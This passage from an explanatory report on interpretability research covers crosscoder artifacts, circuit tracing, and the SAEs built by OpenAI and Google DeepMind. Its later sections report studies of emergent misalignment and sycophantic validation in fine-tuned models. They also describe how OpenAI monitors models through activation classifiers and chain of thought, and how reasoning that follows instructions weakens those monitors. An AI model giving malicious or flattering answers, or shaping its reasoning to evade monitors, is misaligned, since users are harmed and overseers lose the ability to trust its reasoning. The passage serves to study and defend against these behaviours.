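A more basic problem was that a latent with no base direction might still represent something in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty on activation strengths can produce such latents in two ways.

They call the first "complete shrinkage." Suppose a concept adds 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. As with shrinkage in an ordinary SAE, the best reconstruction falls short of the true amount by λ/2, so it is 2.5 for the chat model. For the base model, 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, so the best value is zero. The latent now looks chat-only, although the concept is present in both models and just weaker in the base model.

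The other is latent decoupling, in which two model-specific latents represent a concept that both models share. Suppose the concept adds 3 units to each model. One shared latent that reconstructs 2.5 in each incurs a penalty of 5. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that reconstruct 2.5 each incur the same penalty and leave the same error. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and if training settles on the pair, one common concept looks like two differences. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with both latents pointing in the same direction.

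They fix this by dropping the penalty and using BatchTopK, a relative of OpenAI's TopK. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a small but useful base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept, because a pair of latents takes up two of the n × k places and a shared latent takes up only one.

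Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling to check individual latents. For a supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the part of the base model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. A large multiple suggests complete shrinkage. They then do the same for the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct, where a large multiple suggests that other latents represent the concept. They compare both multiples with the corresponding ones for the chat model.

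They trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, each averaging 100 active latents. The version with the penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The BatchTopK version produced fewer, and most passed. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues released had the same problem as the penalty version, as did crosscoders for Llama 3 models.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter to behaviour. They added the contribution of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked more chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the penalty, the half that looked more chat-specific did slightly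 worse than the other half. Comparing direction lengths therefore did not help identify which latents mattered in Anthropic's original design, but it worked well with BatchTopK.

BatchTopK did not capture more of the difference overall, though. With all latents in use, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens and 59% over full responses. A simpler intervention matched or slightly beat the best half of the latents. It used the chat model's real activations only at template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues had avoided Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, so they may have missed latents that depend on it.

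The crosscoder from Minder and colleagues cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now activates in different situations. The researchers also tested only small models. Without Claude's activations, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the thousands of model-specific latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are real.

### How circuit tracing works

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computes it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented a method for following the computation. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder can therefore replace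 the MLP, with readable latents in place of neurons.

The method has six steps:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A concept that lasts through ten layers can then have one latent instead of ten. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and smaller ones on an 18-layer test model.
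2. **Put it in place of the MLPs.** Attention works as before. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only prompts where the original model had been right with less than 80% confidence, so very easy predictions did not raise the score.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researcher adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. The researcher also freezes the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The output now matches the original exactly, and each latent's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier points.
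4. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. The strength of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. A latent with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
5. **Prune it.** An algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, whether directly or through other nodes. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so people still have to group similar latents by hand.
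6. **Test it.** The researcher changes a latent in the original model and checks whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts.

For example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to latents that promote the word's first letter, and then to latents that promote "DAG".

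The corrections guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The transcoder may compute the same output in a different way from the model, so the main evidence for a graph comes from the tests in step 6. Ameisen and colleagues found that these tests generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

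### Replications of circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues published training guidance, details of the pruning and the code for viewing graphs. An open library, circuit-tracer, soon supplied the rest. According to its PyPI page, the library computes the graph for a model with trained transcoders, displays it, and lets users test it by setting latents to chosen values. Anthropic says that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in the company's fellowship programme, mentored by two of the original paper's main authors. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues later described it in a workshop paper, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). The library makes replication by others much easier, but is not itself an independent check.

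The interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own version of circuit tracing and chose a harder test. Earlier research had partly worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Certain neurons promote two-digit numbers above the starting year and suppress those below it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested whether circuit tracing would find the same mechanism.

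They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on 100 million tokens of web text. On average, 79 latents were active, and the replacement model's top token matched GPT-2's 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's figure. They selected the most influential latents from the graph for the 1711 prompt, then varied the starting year to see what each one did.

Many of the latents were clearly related to larger numbers. One fired before later dates, even when the date was in Roman numerals, but its effect barely depended on the starting year. It promoted endings above about 60 whatever the start, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another acted only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, and promoted endings from about 10 to 30. The researchers also found latents for odd and even numbers, which have no obvious use in this task. The neurons in the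 earlier study had a threshold that changed with the starting year, whereas the transcoder split the task into crude general rules and narrow special cases. Goodfire found relevant parts of the computation but did not reproduce the earlier study's explanation of how it works.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly reviewed Anthropic's circuit-tracing method. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al.) reports that several groups had re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The circuit-tracer library worked with Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. At first it used a separate transcoder for each layer, including some from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had written another library.

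The clearest success is two-step reasoning. When Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas activate first, then latents that promote "Austin". The graph also shows shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. In a small Llama model, researchers found latents that mark where a clause ends, which matter in ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Changing those latents changed how the model continued the sentence, which is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

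The review also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation than separate transcoders of similar total size, as Anthropic had found. The gap was not large, so separate transcoders are still useful for groups with little computing power. Adding a direct connection around the latents lowered a separate transcoder's reconstruction error but did not improve the graphs, so reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to choosing a design.

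The review describes failures more serious than a few missing nodes. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show something closer to a lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not its geometry. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, the researchers could not trace the important path at all because there were too many error nodes.

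Researchers have continued to work on the missing attention step. By 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts latents and graphs, listed Fudan University's version of circuit tracing with interpretable attention.

### Which kinds of claim replicated

Outside researchers have most consistently reproduced the claim that these methods find many interpretable features in a language model, some of which affect its output in ways that fit their labels. They did so with different models, training texts and code, often on very modest hardware.

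Claims about the model's structure based on these units held up less well. Reproducing a result with the same method is weak evidence that the result is accurate. Kissane and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's three groups of latents because they used the same kind of loss, so they also reproduced its bias. It took a different loss and a separate test to expose that bias. Goodfire's study was similarly informative because it compared the method with an account that didn't depend on transcoders.

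The replicators were also not wholly separate from Anthropic. Anthropic's authors advised Nanda, who worked on the main crosscoder replication, the paper by Minder and colleagues, and the joint review. This is less worrying because the replicators released enough weights and code for sceptics to check much of the work. Minder and colleagues, for example, checked the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues.

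A bigger limitation is that these replications used models with at most a few billion parameters. According to the joint review, the behaviours found in them are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only companies that own large commercial models could provide evidence that the methods work on them.

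## OpenAI's scaled autoencoders and their later use

OpenAI was one of the few organisations that could try SAEs on a large commercial model. In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Gao and colleagues reported training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They had to change the training method to train one that large, and Alibaba's Qwen team later reused their method. OpenAI has since used SAEs to investigate why some of its models misbehave, but in its accounts of that work it doesn't mention changing or holding back any model as a result.

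### The TopK rule

The SAEs described so far mostly rely on a penalty to keep latents off, and someone has to choose its weight, λ. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their encoder computes a strength for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The decoder stays the same. Makhzani and Frey had proposed this rule in 2013 under the name "k-sparse autoencoder".

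TopK avoids shrinkage because the loss no longer includes a penalty on strengths. In the earlier example with x = (2, 1) and λ = 3, the best strength for the first latent on its own was 0.5, although the first entry of x is 2. With k = 1, the loss for that latent is (2 − s)² + 1, which is smallest at s = 2. To check this on real SAEs, the researchers kept the same latents on and refitted their strengths. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs with the penalty but not in TopK ones. Refitting closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs, so TopK probably also chooses better latents.

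TopK also removes a lot of tuning, because someone who wants 64 active latents can set k to 64. With the penalty, λ affects L0 only indirectly, so they have to train several SAEs and see which λ comes closest. For their penalty baselines on GPT-2 small, the OpenAI researchers tried five values of λ and four learning rates.

On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs at the same sparsity, and about as well as Google DeepMind's gated design. The lead over standard SAEs grew as the autoencoders got larger. One drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token is. The later BatchTopK removes that restriction. A TopK SAE also adapts to the k used in training, and its reconstructions get worse if it later uses many more latents. Adding a second loss term with 4k active latents fixes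 this but makes reconstructions at k slightly less accurate.

### Keeping latents alive

A latent that never reaches the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal. Up to 90% of latents died when the researchers did nothing about this, but they found two remedies.

The first is to initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent at first responds to the same direction it writes. Training can then make the two directions differ.

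The second is an extra loss term called AuxK. During training, the researchers flag as dead every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens. They compute the SAE's error on each activation, e = x − x̂, and reconstruct it using the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them. They then add ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss, where ê is the reconstructed error. Dead latents learn to represent what the live ones miss, until some of them are useful enough to reach the top k. AuxK adds about 10% to the compute required. Anthropic's resampling had a similar aim but moved dead latents only a few times in a run, whereas AuxK trains them continuously.

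With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 SAE were dead. By the same test, 65% were dead in Anthropic's largest SAE. OpenAI's SAE was half the size but had more live latents, about 15 million compared with 12 million.

TopK's better accuracy on GPT-2 small has a different explanation, since the standard SAEs in that comparison had few dead latents too.

### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues also measured how reconstruction error falls as an SAE grows. They expressed the error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. Like Anthropic, they looked for the lowest error that a given amount of compute could achieve, but they thought this approach hard to justify. The purpose of training an SAE is to get good latents, and a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily without having better ones. They therefore also trained SAEs of each size until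 they stopped improving. For GPT-4 SAEs with n latents, of which k are active, the results fitted this formula:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so it sets a floor. At k = 32, doubling the number of latents cuts the first term by about 11%. The floor is about 0.20, so if the formula held for any n, even an unlimited number of latents would leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained. At k = 128, doubling the number of latents cuts the first term by about 14%, and the floor is about 0.18.

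The error floor surprised the researchers, since an SAE of unlimited width could in principle have no error. They suspect that activations contain some material with little structure, possibly pure noise. If so, sparse features do not completely describe the residual stream.

Large SAEs also take a lot of compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the latents therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and, because each token takes about twice as much compute to process, roughly three times the compute. OpenAI lacked the compute to keep training the 16-million-latent SAE until it stopped improving. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement accompanying the paper, a full map of a leading model's concepts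 might take billions or trillions of latents.

### New measures of quality

Low error doesn't guarantee useful latents, so the researchers tried several other measures besides spliced loss.

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe loss | For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language, fit a simple classifier to every latent separately and keep the best | Generally better with more latents |
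| Explainability | Describe a latent by short patterns of tokens, then count false alarms and missed activations | Generally better with more latents and fewer active ones |
| Explanation reconstruction | Replace the latents' strengths with those that the patterns predict, decode them, and measure spliced loss | Explained more of GPT-2 small than pairs of neighbouring tokens did |
| Ablation sparsity | Switch off one latent and estimate how many next-token scores change | 10–14% of scores, compared with 60% for single entries of the residual stream |

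To calculate ablation sparsity, the researchers count changes of different sizes by adding up their sizes, squaring the total, and dividing by the sum of the squared changes. If four scores change by 1 and the rest stay the same, the result is 4²/4 = 4. The researchers then divide this result by the total number of scores to get a percentage.

The best number of active latents, k, depends on the measure, so a researcher has to choose it according to what the SAE is for. A larger k made latents harder to describe with token patterns, but it improved probe loss and ablation sparsity until k came close to the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. At that point, many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

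Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small. Only the probe results also cover GPT-4, where scores improved during training even though the SAE was not trained on labels. But probe tasks can test only for concepts that researchers think of, and the team found the measure noisy. Most latents in the GPT-2 SAEs seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, but in GPT-4 a large fraction of such activations did not fit a single clear meaning.

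### The GPT-4 autoencoder

The team trained its largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Anthropic had chosen the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, but OpenAI's researchers wanted a late layer that would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They used passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledged that this might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They found a latent for phrases about things being flawed and others for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. Some responded to the same concept in several languages.

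The SAE's spliced loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. For example, if training with a tenth of the compute raised the loss by 12%, an SAE that raised the loss by 12% would count as losing 90% of the compute. The result therefore does not mean that the SAE captured only a tenth of what GPT-4 represents.

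The figure is still discouraging because a model trained with a tenth of the compute is noticeably weaker, so the SAE probably misses some of what makes GPT-4 better than its predecessors. Safety researchers may most want to understand those abilities. The figure also covers reconstruction at only one layer, and outsiders can't easily check it without knowing how loss falls with compute in models like GPT-4.

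### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, code for using them, and an online viewer that showed latents from both GPT-2 small and the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE. It did not release the weights of the GPT-4 SAE, the activations used to train it, or GPT-4 itself, and it gave no reason in the announcement.

OpenAI shared more than Anthropic, which had not released any trained SAEs. The paper also gives enough training detail for others to apply the method to any open model. But the claims about GPT-4's latents were as hard to check as Anthropic's claims about Claude.

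The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, are among the paper's nine authors. Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, on the day of the release, that both had left the company within the previous month. The acknowledgements thank another colleague for supporting the project after the two left.

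OpenAI hoped the latents would soon help it monitor and steer its models, and said it planned to test this on its most advanced ones.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The best-known later study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. For example, a model trained to give inaccurate health advice may start giving malicious answers to questions about other subjects.

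In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which OpenAI first posted in June 2025, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They found it after fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad advice in other fields. It also appeared in reasoning models after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, and in models without safety training.

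The researchers compared each model before and after the harmful training, using an SAE with 2 million latents trained on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran both versions on a small set of open-ended prompts and ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen. Because testing all 2 million latents would have taken too much compute, they steered with only the highest-ranked ones, one at a time, and had a language model grade the answers.

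Several of the latents corresponded to misaligned characters, or "personas". The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Steering towards it made a normal model misaligned, and steering away from it made misaligned models behave better. The latent could also help predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment.

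This is stronger evidence than the Golden Gate demonstration because it doesn't rely on steering alone. The latents had also become more active in the misaligned models without any steering.

The design also avoids the false differences that affected crosscoders. It applies a single SAE, trained in advance, to both versions of the model, so nothing in the SAE's training favors latents that belong to only one of them. However, the SAE may have no latent for a concept that the model first learns during fine-tuning. This may not matter much for emergent misalignment, which seems to bring out characters that the base model already represents.

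*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a later OpenAI post from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen the most. Many of the ten that best restored good behaviour relate to answering questions or giving advice. The latent with the largest fall was also the most effective. In web text it fires on instructions and explanations, and in conversations it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Raising its activation brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

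Lowering many of these latents in a normal model did little to make it misaligned. The post therefore describes them as protective and the toxic persona as an active cause. The researchers steered at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. This is a large change, so the result is better evidence of what the latent can do than of how much it normally contributes.

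The practical value of the SAE in this work is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour, which doesn't require an SAE. OpenAI also noted that reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, was useful for understanding its behaviour. It thought SAEs could be useful for models that don't write out their reasoning, and for reasoning models if their written reasoning becomes less informative in future.

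### Tracing misaligned answers to latents

The persona study could have missed important latents, because those whose activation changes most are not necessarily the ones that cause the bad behaviour. Its method also requires two closely related models to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to solve both problems with a method that needs only one model.

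They collect a good and a bad answer to the same prompt from the same model. For each latent, they ask how much less likely an answer would be if the prompt's activations had only their average amount of that latent's direction. Running the model again for each of about 2 million latents would take too long, so they use an estimate:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g measures how the answer's loss responds to small changes in a. The dot product keeps only the part along d. Suppose moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. The attribution is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the loss would rise by about 0.6 if the activation were moved back to average along d. The researchers average this over the prompt, subtract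 the good answer's figure from the bad answer's, and average again over many pairs. The estimate is poor when the change in loss is far from proportional to the change in activation.

The first test used 35 pairs of answers and a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case, the researchers used steering to test the 100 latents with the highest attribution. Compared with the 100 latents whose activations changed most, more of these latents changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

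The same latent came first in both tests. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because in ordinary text it activates most strongly on heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language. It would be useful to know whether two such different problems have a common cause, but a latent that makes any answer more extreme might raise both scores for that reason alone.

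The method uses the SAE only as a list of directions and does not use its encoder. The researchers did not compare their latents with directions found without an SAE, such as the difference between average activations on good and bad answers. They showed that attribution finds better latents than the earlier ranking, but not that an SAE is necessary.

### OpenAI's models in 2026

SAEs are harder to find in OpenAI's checks on the models it sells. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from September, has detailed sections on alignment and on how well other systems can monitor the model, but neither reports an SAE result. Their evidence comes from the model's actions and its chain of thought. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted signs of misbehaviour.

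OpenAI monitors internal activations in its products. For some higher-risk uses, it runs what it calls activation classifiers, which detect patterns suggesting that the model is about to produce harmful content. When they detect such a pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model and first deployed them with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of the models covered by its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). OpenAI's description fits probes and doesn't mention SAE latents. Probes are a natural choice because OpenAI already knows which kinds of content it wants to detect, while SAEs are mainly attractive for their potential to reveal something nobody thought to look for.

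OpenAI may soon need more methods that read activations, because chains of thought are becoming less reliable evidence. In one test, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol at similar reasoning lengths. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked, and warns that the company can rely on it less and less. He wants to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. The essay does not mention SAEs. Pachocki compares studying small mechanisms inside a model to neuroscience, which yields insights but no full description of the whole.

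In its accounts of its SAE work, OpenAI doesn't name any model that it retrained, delayed or altered because of an SAE finding. It might use SAEs in ways it hasn't described, but it has published a great deal about its other checks, including the weaknesses of its monitors. Most likely, its researchers use SAEs to diagnose problems, and the company bases product decisions on other evidence.

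## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind trained SAEs on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and released them publicly, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI did not release the SAEs for their commercial models. Gemma Scope came out in July 2024 for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for Gemma 3. Anyone can download the language model together with its SAEs and test a latent on new text.

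Neither suite covers Gemini, Google's commercial model family. The names Gemma and Gemini are easy to confuse, and InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) wrongly describes the second suite as tools for Gemini 3.

### JumpReLU

Both suites use an SAE design called JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced in the same month as the first suite's release. JumpReLU addresses a weakness of ReLU, which often counts a latent as active when its concept is absent. The encoder computes a number for each latent that is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, but the low number is often still slightly above zero, which is enough for ReLU to count the latent as active. Lowering the latent's offset removes these false activations, but it also reduces the latent's strength by the same amount when the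 concept is present.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, θ. The latent's strength is zero if the encoder output is below θ and equals that output if it is above. With θ = 0.5, an encoder output of 0.4 becomes 0 and an output of 2 stays at 2. ReLU with the offset lowered by 0.5 would turn the 2 into 1.5.

The loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

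In the earlier example with x = (2, 1), two latents that reconstruct x exactly now have a loss of 2λ. Using only the first latent, at strength 2, gives a loss of 1 + λ, and using no latents gives 5. The loss is therefore lowest with two latents when λ is below 1, with one when λ is between 1 and 4, and with none when λ is above 4. Raising λ reduces the number of active latents without shrinking the strengths of those that remain.

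The difficulty is in training the thresholds. Gradient training works by measuring how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter. For any single activation, a tiny change in θ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the loss doesn't respond and θ would never move. Averaged over a very large number of activations, however, a small increase in θ does switch the latent off for a few of them, so the average loss has a slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out what it is:

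slope = (benefit − λ) × density

The benefit is the average amount by which the latent reduces the squared error on activations where the encoder's value for it is right at the threshold. The density measures how common those activations are. If the benefit is 0.3 and λ is 0.2, the latent reduces the error by more than the penalty λ adds, so training lowers θ and the latent activates more often. If λ is 0.4, the penalty exceeds the benefit and training raises θ.

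Hardly any activation in a batch lands exactly on the threshold, so the researchers estimate the slope from activations within a narrow window around it. Machine learning researchers call this kind of substitute for a missing slope a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow to contain many activations, and biased if the window is wide enough to include activations that are not borderline. A width of 0.001 worked well across layers once the team rescaled the activations to an average squared length of 1. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and training adjusts all the other parameters purely to reconstruct the activation.

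Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can use more latents on a complicated token than on a simple one, because λ controls only the average number used per token. It also doesn't need to find the k largest of 131,072 values for each token. For researchers who want to set sparsity directly, as with TopK, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest penalizing the squared difference between L0 and a target.

DeepMind's researchers compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs, each with 131,072 latents, on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU had a lower spliced loss than their earlier gated design and matched or slightly beat TopK. Five people rated 405 latents in total and found the three designs about equally interpretable. Automated ratings by Gemini Flash also differed only slightly between designs. That test was fairly easy, because Gemini Flash had to predict a latent's activity on the same passages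 it had used to write the explanation. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement", which seems right.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also both have some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in any SAE, but they are a larger share of the latents active on an average token. An SAE with 75 of them would average more than 7.5 active per token, out of perhaps 50 or 100 active latents in all.

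### What Gemma Scope contains

Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs at every layer so researchers could follow a computation through the whole model. Most earlier SAEs for large models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, covered one layer.

| Gemma 2 model | Where the SAEs read | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | Three places in each of 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536, with up to about 1 million at selected layers |
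| 9B, base | Three places in each of 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072, with up to about 1 million at selected layers |
| 27B, base | Residual stream at three of 46 layers | 131,072 |
| 9B, chat | Residual stream at three of 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |

For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained SAEs of two sizes on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of 68 layers. That makes 408 SAEs, which accounts for most of the "more than 400" in the main release. The team trained several versions of each at different levels of sparsity, so the full count is over 2,000. The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. The team also released a set of transcoders for the 2B model. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone reuse the SAEs, even commercially, if they give credit.

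### Why so few groups could have made it

Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The whole project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the release announcement, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that it used about 15% of the computing power needed to train Gemma 2 9B.

Storage was as much of a problem as computing power. A token of text takes up a few bytes, but its activation at one place in Gemma 2 9B takes up about 14 kilobytes. Eight billion of these activations take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes.

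Instead of storing activations, the team could have run Gemma again each time it needed them. It calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days would usually cost at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. Storing them also let the researchers retrain an SAE with a different sparsity whenever they wanted. They note that generating activations as needed might be better for someone who knew all the training settings in advance or who lacked fast disks.

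The disks also had to be fast. An SAE is a very shallow network, so each training step is short and the chips soon need more data. On eight of Google's TPU chips, an SAE with 131,072 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. That required more than a gibibyte of data per second for a single SAE, and the team was training many at once. It set up servers that read each batch from disk once and sent it to every SAE training on the same place in the same layer. If one job fell behind, the servers could read the missed batches again.

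At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. A well-equipped university could train one such SAE, and many groups have trained smaller ones, but a university would struggle to train 2,000 and provide 20 pebibytes of fast storage. Lieberum and colleagues say they released the SAEs because the resources needed to train them were limiting SAE research outside industry.

### How good the SAEs are

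Wider SAEs gave a lower spliced loss at the same sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues doubted that the widest SAE is always the most useful, since some of its extra latents may only split existing ones. To let others study this, they released a series of SAEs at one layer of each of the two smaller models, with widths doubling from 16,384 to 524,288 latents.

Reconstruction error was close to zero for the first few tokens of a text, then rose quickly, and in the residual stream it kept rising slowly after that. Tests on short passages may therefore make an SAE look better than tests on long ones would. Among subsets of the Pile, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The team suspects they did poorly on the proceedings because they were trained mostly on English text.

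The most useful result for outside researchers is that SAEs trained only on the base version of Gemma 2 9B can also be used on the chat version. The team had the chat model write 1,024 answers and then spliced in the base SAEs. Prediction loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model, though the base SAEs did worse on a direct measure of reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly existing features are active, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a base SAE is good enough for much research on chat models, but it could still miss a new feature that matters for safety.

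### Gemma Scope 2

In its official announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind says that, to its knowledge, the second suite is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. It differs from the first suite mainly in coverage.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
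| Chat versions | Three layers of one model | Every layer of all five |
| Transcoders | 2B only | Every layer of every model |
| Tools that span layers | None | Crosscoders for every size, and cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Trained parameters | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The team also changed how it made SAEs for chat models. For the first suite, it mostly reused ordinary documents, adding the markers that Gemma's chat format puts around each turn. For the second, it took people's prompts from two public collections, had each chat model answer them, and fine-tuned the base model's SAEs on the results, according to the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). This should make the chat SAEs better for studying refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around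 a model's safety training), since these happen in conversations.

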